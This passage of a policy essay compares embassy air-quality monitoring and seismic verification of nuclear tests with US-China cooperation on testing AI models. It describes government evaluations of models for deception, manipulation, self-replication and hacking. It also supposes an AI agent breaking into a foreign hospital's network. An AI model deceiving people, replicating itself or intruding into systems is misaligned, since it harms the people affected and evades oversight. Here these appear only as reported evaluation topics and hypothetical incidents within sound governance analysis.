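But the embassy had been publishing for three years by then, and the readings had little effect until Chinese citizens took them up. Many people had not seen smog as pollution. Eric Zou, an economist who grew up in Shanghai, told Texas Public Radio's *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (2026) that people often called it fog. Chinese scientists had been measuring PM2.5 since the late 1990s. The central government also had its own reason to want honest figures, because it was using them to judge local officials. At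 most five of the first 74 cities in the Chinese network had an American monitor, so fear of being contradicted by the Americans can hardly explain the network's size.

The first cities started publishing air-quality readings before the famous smog of January 2013, which began around the 10th, though smog is sometimes credited with prompting them. The episode may have sped up the extension of the monitoring network to the rest of the country.

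Evidence from other countries suggests that embassy monitors help reduce air pollution. Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, used satellite measurements to study places where monitoring had been poor. Their data covered 466 cities in 136 countries, 50 of which had embassy monitors, according to CREA's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*. Satellites can measure cities with and without monitors in the same way, so the researchers could compare how pollution changed in each group. Pollution fell by an average of 10% in cities with embassy monitors, Feng reports.

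An outside economist quoted by Schoenberger thinks the likely reason is that greater awareness pushed local officials to act. The 10% would be too high if Washington tended to put monitors in cities that were about to clean up anyway. It is also an average across many countries, and China may not have been typical, since it had its own scientists and a strong central government.

The estimated benefits are large but depend heavily on the assumption that the whole city benefited. On that assumption, CREA estimates that the median city avoided 895 deaths and saved $465 million. The University of Queensland (2022), where La Nauze then worked, estimated A$171 million a year, roughly a quarter as much.

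China's own monitoring network had effects that no embassy could have produced alone. Cities joined it in waves during 2013 and 2014, and *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared those already in the network with those still waiting. Once a city had joined, residents did more to avoid bad air and spent more on protective products, which reduced deaths from pollution. Even on conservative estimates, the health benefits were about ten times the cost. People were evidently willing to act on their own government's figures once they could see them every hour.

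The embassy therefore probably brought China's PM2.5 monitoring forward, perhaps by a few years, and helped make hourly figures the norm. The Chinese government was worried about smog and about its local officials, so it would very likely have built a similar network eventually.

### Washington stops publishing

The State Department stopped publishing air-quality readings from all its embassies and consulates on 4 March 2025. It blamed "funding constraints", although Rick Duke, a former American climate official, told CBS News that the system cost a trivial amount to maintain. The monitors kept running, so the American government still had the data. Stanway reports that the government soon removed more than 17 years of readings from its public website, and cites an estimate that at least 34 countries would lose access to reliable data.

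Researchers lost access to data they had already used. Achanta and Aung (2025), in *Air quality indicators*, describe how the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* accepted their study of pollution in five Indian cities, then withdrew the acceptance because readers could no longer get the raw readings. According to Root, scientists in Asia had also used the Bangkok embassy's monitor to calibrate cheaper sensors.

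Pollution may have risen as well. Texas Public Radio describes a study of 46 cities by Zoe Yiyuan Zhou and colleagues, who found that satellite readings of pollution were about 30% higher three to four months after publication ended. The researchers estimate that this corresponds to only about 4% more PM2.5 near the ground. The increase was larger in cities with fewer other monitors, as one would expect if polluters had noticed the reduced scrutiny. But the study cannot show why pollution rose, and levels later fell somewhat.

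Residents of Beijing lost the American readings but could still look up hourly Chinese ones. The Independent's *Scientists around the globe raise concerns* reports that some African countries had depended almost entirely on the American monitors. A government that relies on a rival's measurements without building its own can lose them when the rival's budget or politics change. CAISI's reports on Chinese models stopped in much the same way in 2026.

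### Parallel measurement

Beijing's own officials took the same measurements under Chinese law, so the government never had to say that the Americans were right. This also dealt with Wu's objection that publishing such data was the government's business. Anyone could then compare the two sets of figures and see that they were close, including Chinese citizens who distrusted the embassy and Americans who distrusted the ministry.

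Parallel measurement worked because PM2.5 is a physical quantity, and two instruments a few streets apart sample nearly the same air. Neither side needed the other's permission or confidential records. Each instrument produced 8,760 readings a year, so an official monitor that consistently read 20% low would soon have stood out. The embassy published the concentration as well as the rating, so anyone who preferred the Chinese thresholds could apply them to American data. The two governments could therefore agree on a reading of 70 micrograms even if they disagreed about whether it was "good" or "unhealthy".

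For AI, the nearest equivalent is a public test on an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's V4. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each publish raw scores and leave their governments to decide what score counts as dangerous. This would not work with closed models or held-out tests.

Chips sit inside buildings that outsiders cannot enter, so nobody abroad can check China's official compute count as the embassy could check the air.

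## Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests: evidence that rivals produced together

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth that instruments thousands of kilometres away can record. During the cold war, this let the United States measure Soviet tests without Soviet consent, much as its diplomats later measured Beijing's air. But the two governments argued for more than a decade about what the measurements meant, and began to agree only after scientists from both countries recorded the waves together near the test sites.

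### The argument over 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Both governments promised to respect the limit, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. Under President Reagan it was in "Senate limbo", stuck in arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*

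Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion from its magnitude. The conversion depends on the rock the waves pass through. The rock deep under the Nevada test site is hot and absorbs much of their energy, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lets them through more easily. Widely used formulas for the two sites, with the yield in kilotons, are:

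Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

Eastern Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

A 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 in Kazakhstan. The Nevada formula would put the Soviet test at about 470 kilotons, three times the legal limit. American analysts subtracted a correction for this difference, but they disagreed about its size. An error of a tenth of a magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

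In January 1984 Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. Moscow denied it and accused the Americans of exceeding the limit. Some American seismologists outside the government, including Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, thought the correction was too small and the Soviet tests were legal.

The treaty included a way to settle this. Each side was to give the other the geology of its test sites and the true yields of two past tests in each testing area, which would have shown what seismic signal an explosion of known size produced abroad. But they were to exchange this information only on ratification, and American doubts about Soviet compliance were a reason not to ratify. Each country carried out about 300 more underground tests while the treaty remained unratified (Rombach, 2026, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*).

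### American instruments in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and urged the United States to do the same. Reagan refused, partly because he doubted that anyone could verify a ban. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental non-profit, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations in Kazakhstan, within about 200 km of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, and three around the American test site in Nevada.

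American university seismologists brought the instruments and ran the Kazakh stations with Soviet colleagues, and both sides kept the recordings. The first station was working six weeks after the signing. The recordings showed that the ground there was very quiet and carried high-frequency waves unusually well, which supported the case for a larger correction to Soviet magnitudes. In September 1987 the project set off three chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes, so both sides knew the true size of the explosions they were recording.

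The stations never measured a Soviet weapon, because when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the authorities made the scientists switch off the instruments during the explosions. The project could still help scientists convert seismic magnitude to explosive yield more accurately, but it could not directly show that any particular test was legal.

The project strengthened the case of Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which could say that it had let Americans monitor its moratorium. The Reagan administration was less supportive. It put conditions on visas for the Soviet scientists due to visit Nevada, asking them to attend a demonstration of its preferred method, which uses a cable buried beside the bomb to measure the shock wave. The scientists refused. Congress was more receptive, and in August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests,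 though the measure did not become law.

The two governments made their own joint measurements in 1988. Each brought instruments to an explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. In 1990 they agreed on rules for on-site measurements and ratified the treaty. By then the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

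It is hard to say how much of this the NRDC caused. The CIA had reportedly lowered its estimates of Soviet yields early in 1986, before any of the stations existed, and Gorbachev wanted arms agreements anyway. The stations' clearest effect was to disprove, in July 1986, the claim that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near a test site.

### Twenty years of technical trials

Scientists from both blocs had already been working together in Geneva for a decade. In 1976, the international disarmament conference there accepted a Swedish proposal to create the Group of Scientific Experts, made up of specialists nominated by governments. For most of the next two decades, nobody was negotiating a complete test ban. The group's task was to work out how countries could exchange seismic data, and it left governments to judge whether the data would be good enough to police a treaty.

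The group ran three large trials:

| Trial | What countries sent | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Readings that each country had taken from its own recordings, such as the arrival time and strength of a wave | Shared over the world's weather-data network |
| 1991 | The readings and the recordings themselves | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| From 1995 | Continuous recordings from the main stations | One centre near Washington |

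In the 1984 trial, a country had to trust the foreign staff who had taken the readings, because nobody elsewhere could find a faint signal those staff had missed. Moscow had resisted the routine exchange of full recordings, but dropped its objection in 1986, the year of the NRDC agreement. Running four centres in parallel then proved cumbersome, so the group tried a single one.

These were ordinary engineering problems, and the group solved them when little depended on the answers. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996, after less than three years of talks, and based much of its monitoring system on the group's design.

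### Shared recordings and no verdict

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System to detect them. Of a planned 337 facilities, 307 are working (CTBTO, 2026). They detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. When the network is complete, every point on the continents will be within 20 degrees, about 2,200 km, of at least three of its 50 main seismic stations (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*).

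Host countries usually operate the stations, but to common specifications, and the data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Digital signatures help the centre detect tampering. Software detects possible signals and groups those that came from the same event, and analysts review the results and publish a bulletin. Every member government can get both the raw recordings and the bulletin, so a government that distrusts the analysts can repeat their work.

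The data centre can filter out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to governments, so there is no equivalent yet of the IAEA board's findings of non-compliance. Once the treaty is in force, member governments could vote to send inspectors to a suspicious site. For the treaty to enter into force, nine more of the 44 countries it names must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

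The system works well for large explosions and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. It can also help to clear a country suspected of testing. In February 2022 an event of magnitude 4.8 occurred close to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that the event's seismic waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past Chinese tests.

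Stations on a suspect's own territory are a weaker safeguard because its government can block access to them. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) mentions a 2020 American report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its sensors. The CTBTO said at the time that data from China had stopped in 2018 and resumed by the end of August 2019. Stations in neighbouring countries limit what a government can hide by blocking access, and the recording at the centre of the 2026 dispute came from Kazakhstan.

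### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. The United States had an interest in making this accusation because Trump had announced in October 2025 that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that DiNanno mentioned this announcement immediately before he turned to China.

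The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the monitoring system had recorded nothing on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". He added that the system could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. On 11 February a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the Americans to resume testing.

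The US government gave details on 17 February, when Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan about 720 km from Lop Nur had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT. He said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), but would not say whether the United States had other intelligence. The station belongs to the CTBTO's network, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), so other governments could examine the same signal.

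Floyd then confirmed that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18. CTBTO (2026) gives their approximate coordinates and says that both were too far below the 500-tonne level for the data alone to establish their cause with confidence.

Floyd's two statements are compatible, since an event can be too small to show the characteristics of a nuclear test. But many readers must have taken the first to mean that the instruments had recorded nothing. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cited that statement to support its finding that the databases it searched showed no seismic event at the site. Such databases leave out most small events. Kitov estimates that the CTBTO's bulletin for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

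### What the recordings can support

An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips sideways, produces more shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found strong compressional waves in the signal. It said this could fit an explosion, but that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them. According to Liang's summary of its statement, NORSAR could "not confirm or refute" the American claim.

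NORSAR's caution deserves weight because Norway is an American ally. NORSAR is not entirely separate from the CTBTO, though. It says its staff developed methods that the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna uses.

The pair of signals is not decisive either. An explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two jolts close together, but so can ordinary earthquakes, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 59 km apart, which would rule out a collapse if the coordinates were exact, but they are unlikely to be. At a distance of 720 km, a five-degree error in a signal's direction shifts its estimated source by about 63 km.

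The event's small size also makes the yield uncertain. Ten Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), so even the weakest produced waves about 140 times as large as this event's. Yeaw estimated 10 tonnes for a nuclear explosion in direct contact with hard rock (New Paradigms Forum, *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*). For the same magnitude, the cold war formula for Kazakhstan gives about 5 tonnes and the Nevada formula gives 36. Neither estimate is reliable, because seismologists fitted both formulas to far larger explosions, but the old problem of choosing the right conversion remains.

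Rombach, a researcher at a German policy institute, reports that setting off a bomb in a cavity, known as decoupling, can reduce its apparent yield by a factor of at least 20 to 40. He multiplies Yeaw's figure of 10 tonnes by these factors and gets 200 to 400 tonnes. He says this strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. The argument is partly circular, since the multiplication is valid only if somebody set off a bomb in a cavity. Rombach also refers to two "explosions" where the CTBTO reported two "seismic events", though he accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

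Kitov, a Russian seismologist who used to work at the data centre in Vienna, reanalysed the network's recordings. Normal processing looks for a sudden rise in energy, but he compared the recordings with the waveforms of 76 known events, which can reveal much weaker signals. He knew the date of the alleged test but not the time, so he searched three days and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing and locations suggest that most came from mining and other industry. He did not conclude whether a test had taken place, and analysts would still need to review his automatic results.

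The CTBTO and NORSAR each identified a very small signal from the Lop Nur area at 09:18, and no government appears to have disputed that. The dispute is about what caused the signal. Washington's confidence that it was a nuclear explosion may rest on unpublished intelligence, which would be another case of the disclosure dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe.

Beijing's denial came six days before Yeaw gave the time and magnitude, so Lin could not have responded to those details. But Rombach wrote in August that China had still not offered a convincing alternative explanation. China and Russia had also declined an earlier American invitation to send observers to the Nevada test site. These refusals are weak evidence of guilt, because a government that values secrecy would probably behave the same way even if it were innocent.

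In September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*. The experiment resembles the one American and Soviet scientists carried out in 1987, but its purpose was to refine American methods, so a Chinese seismologist has less reason to accept a formula derived from it.

### Applying the design to AI

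The instruments in Kazakhstan and Nevada were most useful for calibration. An American and a Chinese laboratory could do something similar by running the same public test on the same open-weight model and comparing every answer. If one laboratory's software consistently gave lower scores, both would know by how much before they argued about a model that only one of them could test.

Common raw data would be harder to arrange for AI. The equivalent of a seismic recording is a model's complete answers along with the questions, which let a sceptic check the scoring. CAISI could not share the questions in PortBench without spoiling the test, whereas sharing a recording of an earthquake does not make the next one harder to detect. Rivals could share the answers after retiring a test, but by then the results would describe old models.

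The Geneva trials were held long before governments needed the results, so errors embarrassed nobody. AI testers have less time. Eleven years passed between the first trial and the third, whereas CAISI estimates China's capability lag at only eight months. AI trials would therefore have to concentrate on things that change slowly, such as file formats, security and the rules for reporting a failed test.

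Because the CTBTO leaves the verdict to governments, it can collect data from the United States, China and Russia while they accuse one another. This also allows the accuser to speak first, as Washington did in 2026. An AI body with the same rule could report that a model completed 12 of 41 attacks and let each government decide whether that was dangerous. It would need to state the limits of its tests as prominently as the results. A finding of "no dangerous capability" from a weak test would mislead readers more than Floyd's first statement did.

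Shared data are also of little use if scientists are afraid to work on them. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist, used recordings from stations across Asia, including some in China, to improve estimates of nuclear yields. Chinese authorities detained him in November 2024 as he was leaving Beijing after visiting his parents, and charged him with espionage the following May. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) reports that the US State Department and Air Force had funded his research, and that his supporters suspect a link to the alleged test. China denies holding him wrongfully. Whatever the evidence against Chen, his case would give a Chinese-born AI researcher in Boston good reason to hesitate if invited to compare test results in Beijing.

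## International AI assessments and jointly run tests

American and Soviet seismologists narrowed their differences by recording the same explosions with the same instruments. Governments have cooperated on AI mostly through assessments, which review existing evidence without taking new measurements. China has joined two of these, but no Chinese government body appears to have run an AI test with a Western counterpart.

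### The International AI Safety Report

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments including those of the United States and China commissioned a regular review of the science on advanced AI. Russia did not take part. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, chaired both full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026.

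Much of the work on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) took place in Britain and North America, as its list of contributors shows. The British government owns the copyright, and UK AISI supplies nine of the 14 secretariat staff. The other five work for Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. China nominated a member of the advisory panel, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University are two of the 24 senior advisers, and one of the more than 30 writers works for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that specialises in AI safety. But a Chinese official could fairly complain that the 18 companies that reviewed the draft include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI but no Chinese company.

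The panel has less power than its size suggests. Its members gave technical feedback, which the writers incorporated "where appropriate", and the report states that it does not represent the governments that supported it. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They can soften it in the process, but they cannot easily disown it afterwards. Beijing has not approved any of the AI report, so the presence of its nominee shows only that China was willing to take part.

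The United States did not endorse the second edition. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update published that October, still listed 30 countries on the panel. Bengio and colleagues put the number at 29 the following February. The US Commerce Department's name was on the first edition, but no American body nominated anyone for the second. Bengio said that Washington had commented on drafts and then declined to sign. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been leaving international bodies in general, as it had left the World Health Organization the month before.

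India responded more warmly. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the second edition, weeks after quoting Stanford's ranking against the IMF at Davos. He accepted that there were "significant evidence gaps" and few quantitative benchmarks for managing risk, and argued that safety for poorer countries also depended on fair access to compute and data. He did not cite any of the report's figures. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, covered a Washington seminar on the report and emphasized the need for stronger international coordination, which is Beijing's own position.

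### Where the report's figures come from

The first edition projected that by 2030 developers might train some models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the largest model of 2023. That projection rests on Epoch AI's finding that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Seven years at that rate would multiply it by about 16,000, the same order of magnitude.

The capability figures have similar origins. According to the second edition, AI agents can reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This closely matches METR's estimate of the task length at which leading agents succeed 80% of the time, rather than the 50% success rate METR usually uses. The edition's count of at least 700 million weekly users matches the number OpenAI had announced for ChatGPT.

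The report's claim that AI systems reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is better sourced. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers in 2025, though OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers. Teams from China, Russia, India and the United States enter the Olympiad and accept its marking, so the coordinators had an international reputation before they graded any AI company's answers.

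Some of the people who produce the evidence also help write or review the report. Nestor Maslej, one of its core writers, used to edit Stanford's AI Index. Anson Ho of Epoch AI is in the writing group, and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, was an informal reviewer, as was James Manyika of the index's steering committee. They know the data better than almost anyone, which is a good reason to ask them. But Beijing would still be relying on Epoch for any Epoch estimate in the report, even though the panel has a Chinese member.

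Expert review makes published estimates somewhat more reliable. If, for example, one estimate in five has a serious flaw and reviewers catch half of the flawed ones, one in nine of the remaining estimates is flawed. But reviewers are much better at catching errors of reasoning than errors in inputs. They could notice that an author had confused 16-bit with 64-bit calculations, but they could not tell how many smuggled chips had escaped detection. A panel may therefore make an American estimate more legitimate in Beijing without making it much more accurate.

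### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. Its 40 members write an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The members serve as individuals for three years, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The UN secretary-general proposed 40 of the more than 2,600 applicants, including two Americans, two Chinese experts and an Indian computer scientist, Balaraman Ravindran, and the Assembly had to approve the list.

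In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 countries did not vote. China and Russia voted in favour, as did many American allies. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States objected to who was doing the work, much as Wu Xiaoqing, the Chinese environment official, had objected to who was publishing Beijing's air readings.

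China has consistently supported a UN role in governing AI. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China favoured making that role central, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, reports that Xi Jinping called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" that summer. China and Russia have more influence in the UN than in a project with a British secretariat. Their votes also committed them to nothing, since the panel cannot inspect anyone or bind any government, so the votes are weak evidence that either would accept an unwelcome finding from it.

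The panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel reviews research and does no testing, so it relies on others for estimates of compute and capability. It could make its own estimates only by asking for data. A request from a UN panel for Huawei's and Nvidia's shipment records by country would be hard to enforce but awkward to refuse, especially for a government that says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance.

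The United States no longer backs the Safety Report, though most of its other Western backers still do. Nearly every country except the United States supports the UN panel. If a body's process satisfies China, that may make it look illegitimate in the United States.

### Tests that several governments have run

The government AI institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Russia and India were not among them. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

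Its joint tests have been trials of testing methods, rather like those of the Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, its tendency to make up facts, and its handling of different languages. They found that small differences in how each institute ran the test could change the model's scores.

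Singapore led the next exercise, which covered ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test whether two open-weight models would help with crimes or leak private information. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. An AI system graded the responses, and when the institutes had people check its grades, they found that its reliability also varied by language. A Chinese and an American laboratory could therefore get different scores for the same model on the same questions just because one asked in Mandarin and the other in English, or because they used different graders.

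A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents on fraud, data leaks and hacking. The institutes focused more on what went wrong with the testing than on which model did best. This focus makes it easier for governments to cooperate, because no country loses in a ranking. It also means the network has yet to test whether its members would accept a result that hurt one of them.

No member has had to rely on a rival's evidence. The United States and Britain rated the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, but both governments wanted an accurate picture of the same foreign company. The closest example of rivals testing each other is from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models again in 2026.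 Rival governments should expect to take longer to agree on terms, since even two San Francisco companies under the same laws could not.

### Chinese evaluators

China has testers who could take part in joint tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. In July 2025 the laboratory published results for Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. It sorted the models by whether they crossed a yellow line, which calls for stronger safeguards, or a red line, which calls for a halt to development or deployment.

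None of the models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most of them belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Similarly, according to Bengio and colleagues, several American companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The laboratory and the companies reached their conclusions without coordinating, though they had read the same research and used some of the same kinds of test.

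That agreement is useful because it concerns a shared danger rather than a ranking. It also runs slightly against the interest of a laboratory the Chinese state supports, since it implies that Chinese models need safeguards too.

Concordia AI launched a public platform in late 2025 that compares the risks of about 50 models from Chinese, American and European companies. It is probably the easiest Chinese partner for a Western group to approach, because it is a private organisation, works in English as well as Chinese, and has a writer on the Safety Report. For the same reasons, ministries in Beijing would give its approval less weight than Shanghai AI Laboratory's.

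The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions set up in February 2025, presents itself abroad as the counterpart to the government institutes. It is a coalition of universities, state think tanks and laboratories, with no known testing programme of its own. To arrange a joint test, the US centre, CAISI, would have to work out which member could speak for the Chinese government and which could run the test.

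### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold another for more than two years. Sun (2026), who works at Tsinghua, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the dialogue covered technical risks, global governance and matters of mutual concern. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say they think the meeting stalled partly because of who attended, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

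President Trump and President Xi agreed to revive the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the coming work on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But a Chinese official could hardly call the process equal, because Bessent also told CNBC that there would probably be no such discussions if China were ahead, and that Washington would "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then roll them out to the world, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports.

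Beijing supported the talks while disputing American evidence. In June, a People's Daily Online (2026) article praised the dialogue but accused American institutions and companies of inventing "false narratives" about Chinese AI. China's support for the talks therefore does not imply that it accepts the numbers Americans would bring to them.

In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further round of talks in November. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that he was "not looking to open it up". His testing agency had put China's lag at eight months, and Bessent had earlier suggested that the American lead might be as little as three to six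 months. If an official in Beijing took all these estimates as the American government's view, they could conclude only that the lag is between three months and two years.

The incident channel may do more for trust than the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that one trigger for using it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, a threshold nobody had published.

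A government that gives this kind of warning is reporting something against its own interest. If Washington told Beijing that an American company's AI agent had got into a Chinese hospital's network, it would be admitting an American failure, and Chinese technicians could check the claim against the hospital's records. A few accurate warnings would give each side a record by which to judge the other's later claims, but the first false or missing warning would undermine that record.

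On the eve of the November meetings, Bessent was more specific about testing. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is a change from his remark in May, since "exchange" implies that China has practices worth hearing about. But it is still only an offer to describe methods, which may not show whether two laboratories would give the same model the same score.

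Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would create "joint guardrails", but a short Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The same article reports that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, who joined them for a three-way meeting, said all three broadly agreed on the need to monitor some uses of AI for security threats.

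Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. China's account is compatible with it, since Xinhua quoted Xi as urging both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By late November, neither government appeared to have published a procedure for testing models together.

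Some American researchers think only modest talks will last. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical exchanges that involve no negotiation and exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the regular talks between the United States and China about military encounters at sea, which have survived many crises because the meetings are routine and the subject is narrow.

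### Liu Chong's proposal

The US and Chinese governments have not yet agreed on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders would use "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

On 28 September, Liu Chong proposed that the dialogue begin with shared terms for risk. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. According to a Vietnamese account, Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, he wanted the two countries to define how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He thought AI changed too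 quickly for a fixed line between safe and unsafe, and preferred tracking risks and matching responses to them. Under his proposal, neither side would have to share model weights or core technology.

Liu also argued that American companies should disclose more, because most of their best models are closed and outsiders struggle to judge the risks. The Korean correspondent 최 adds in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* that CICIR is concerned about a few leading companies in effect deciding how the world governs AI.

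The demand suits China, whose companies already release weights and would have less to concede. It is still reasonable, but Chinese companies could fairly be asked to disclose more too, because published weights do not reveal what text a company trained a model on or which dangerous abilities it looked for before release.

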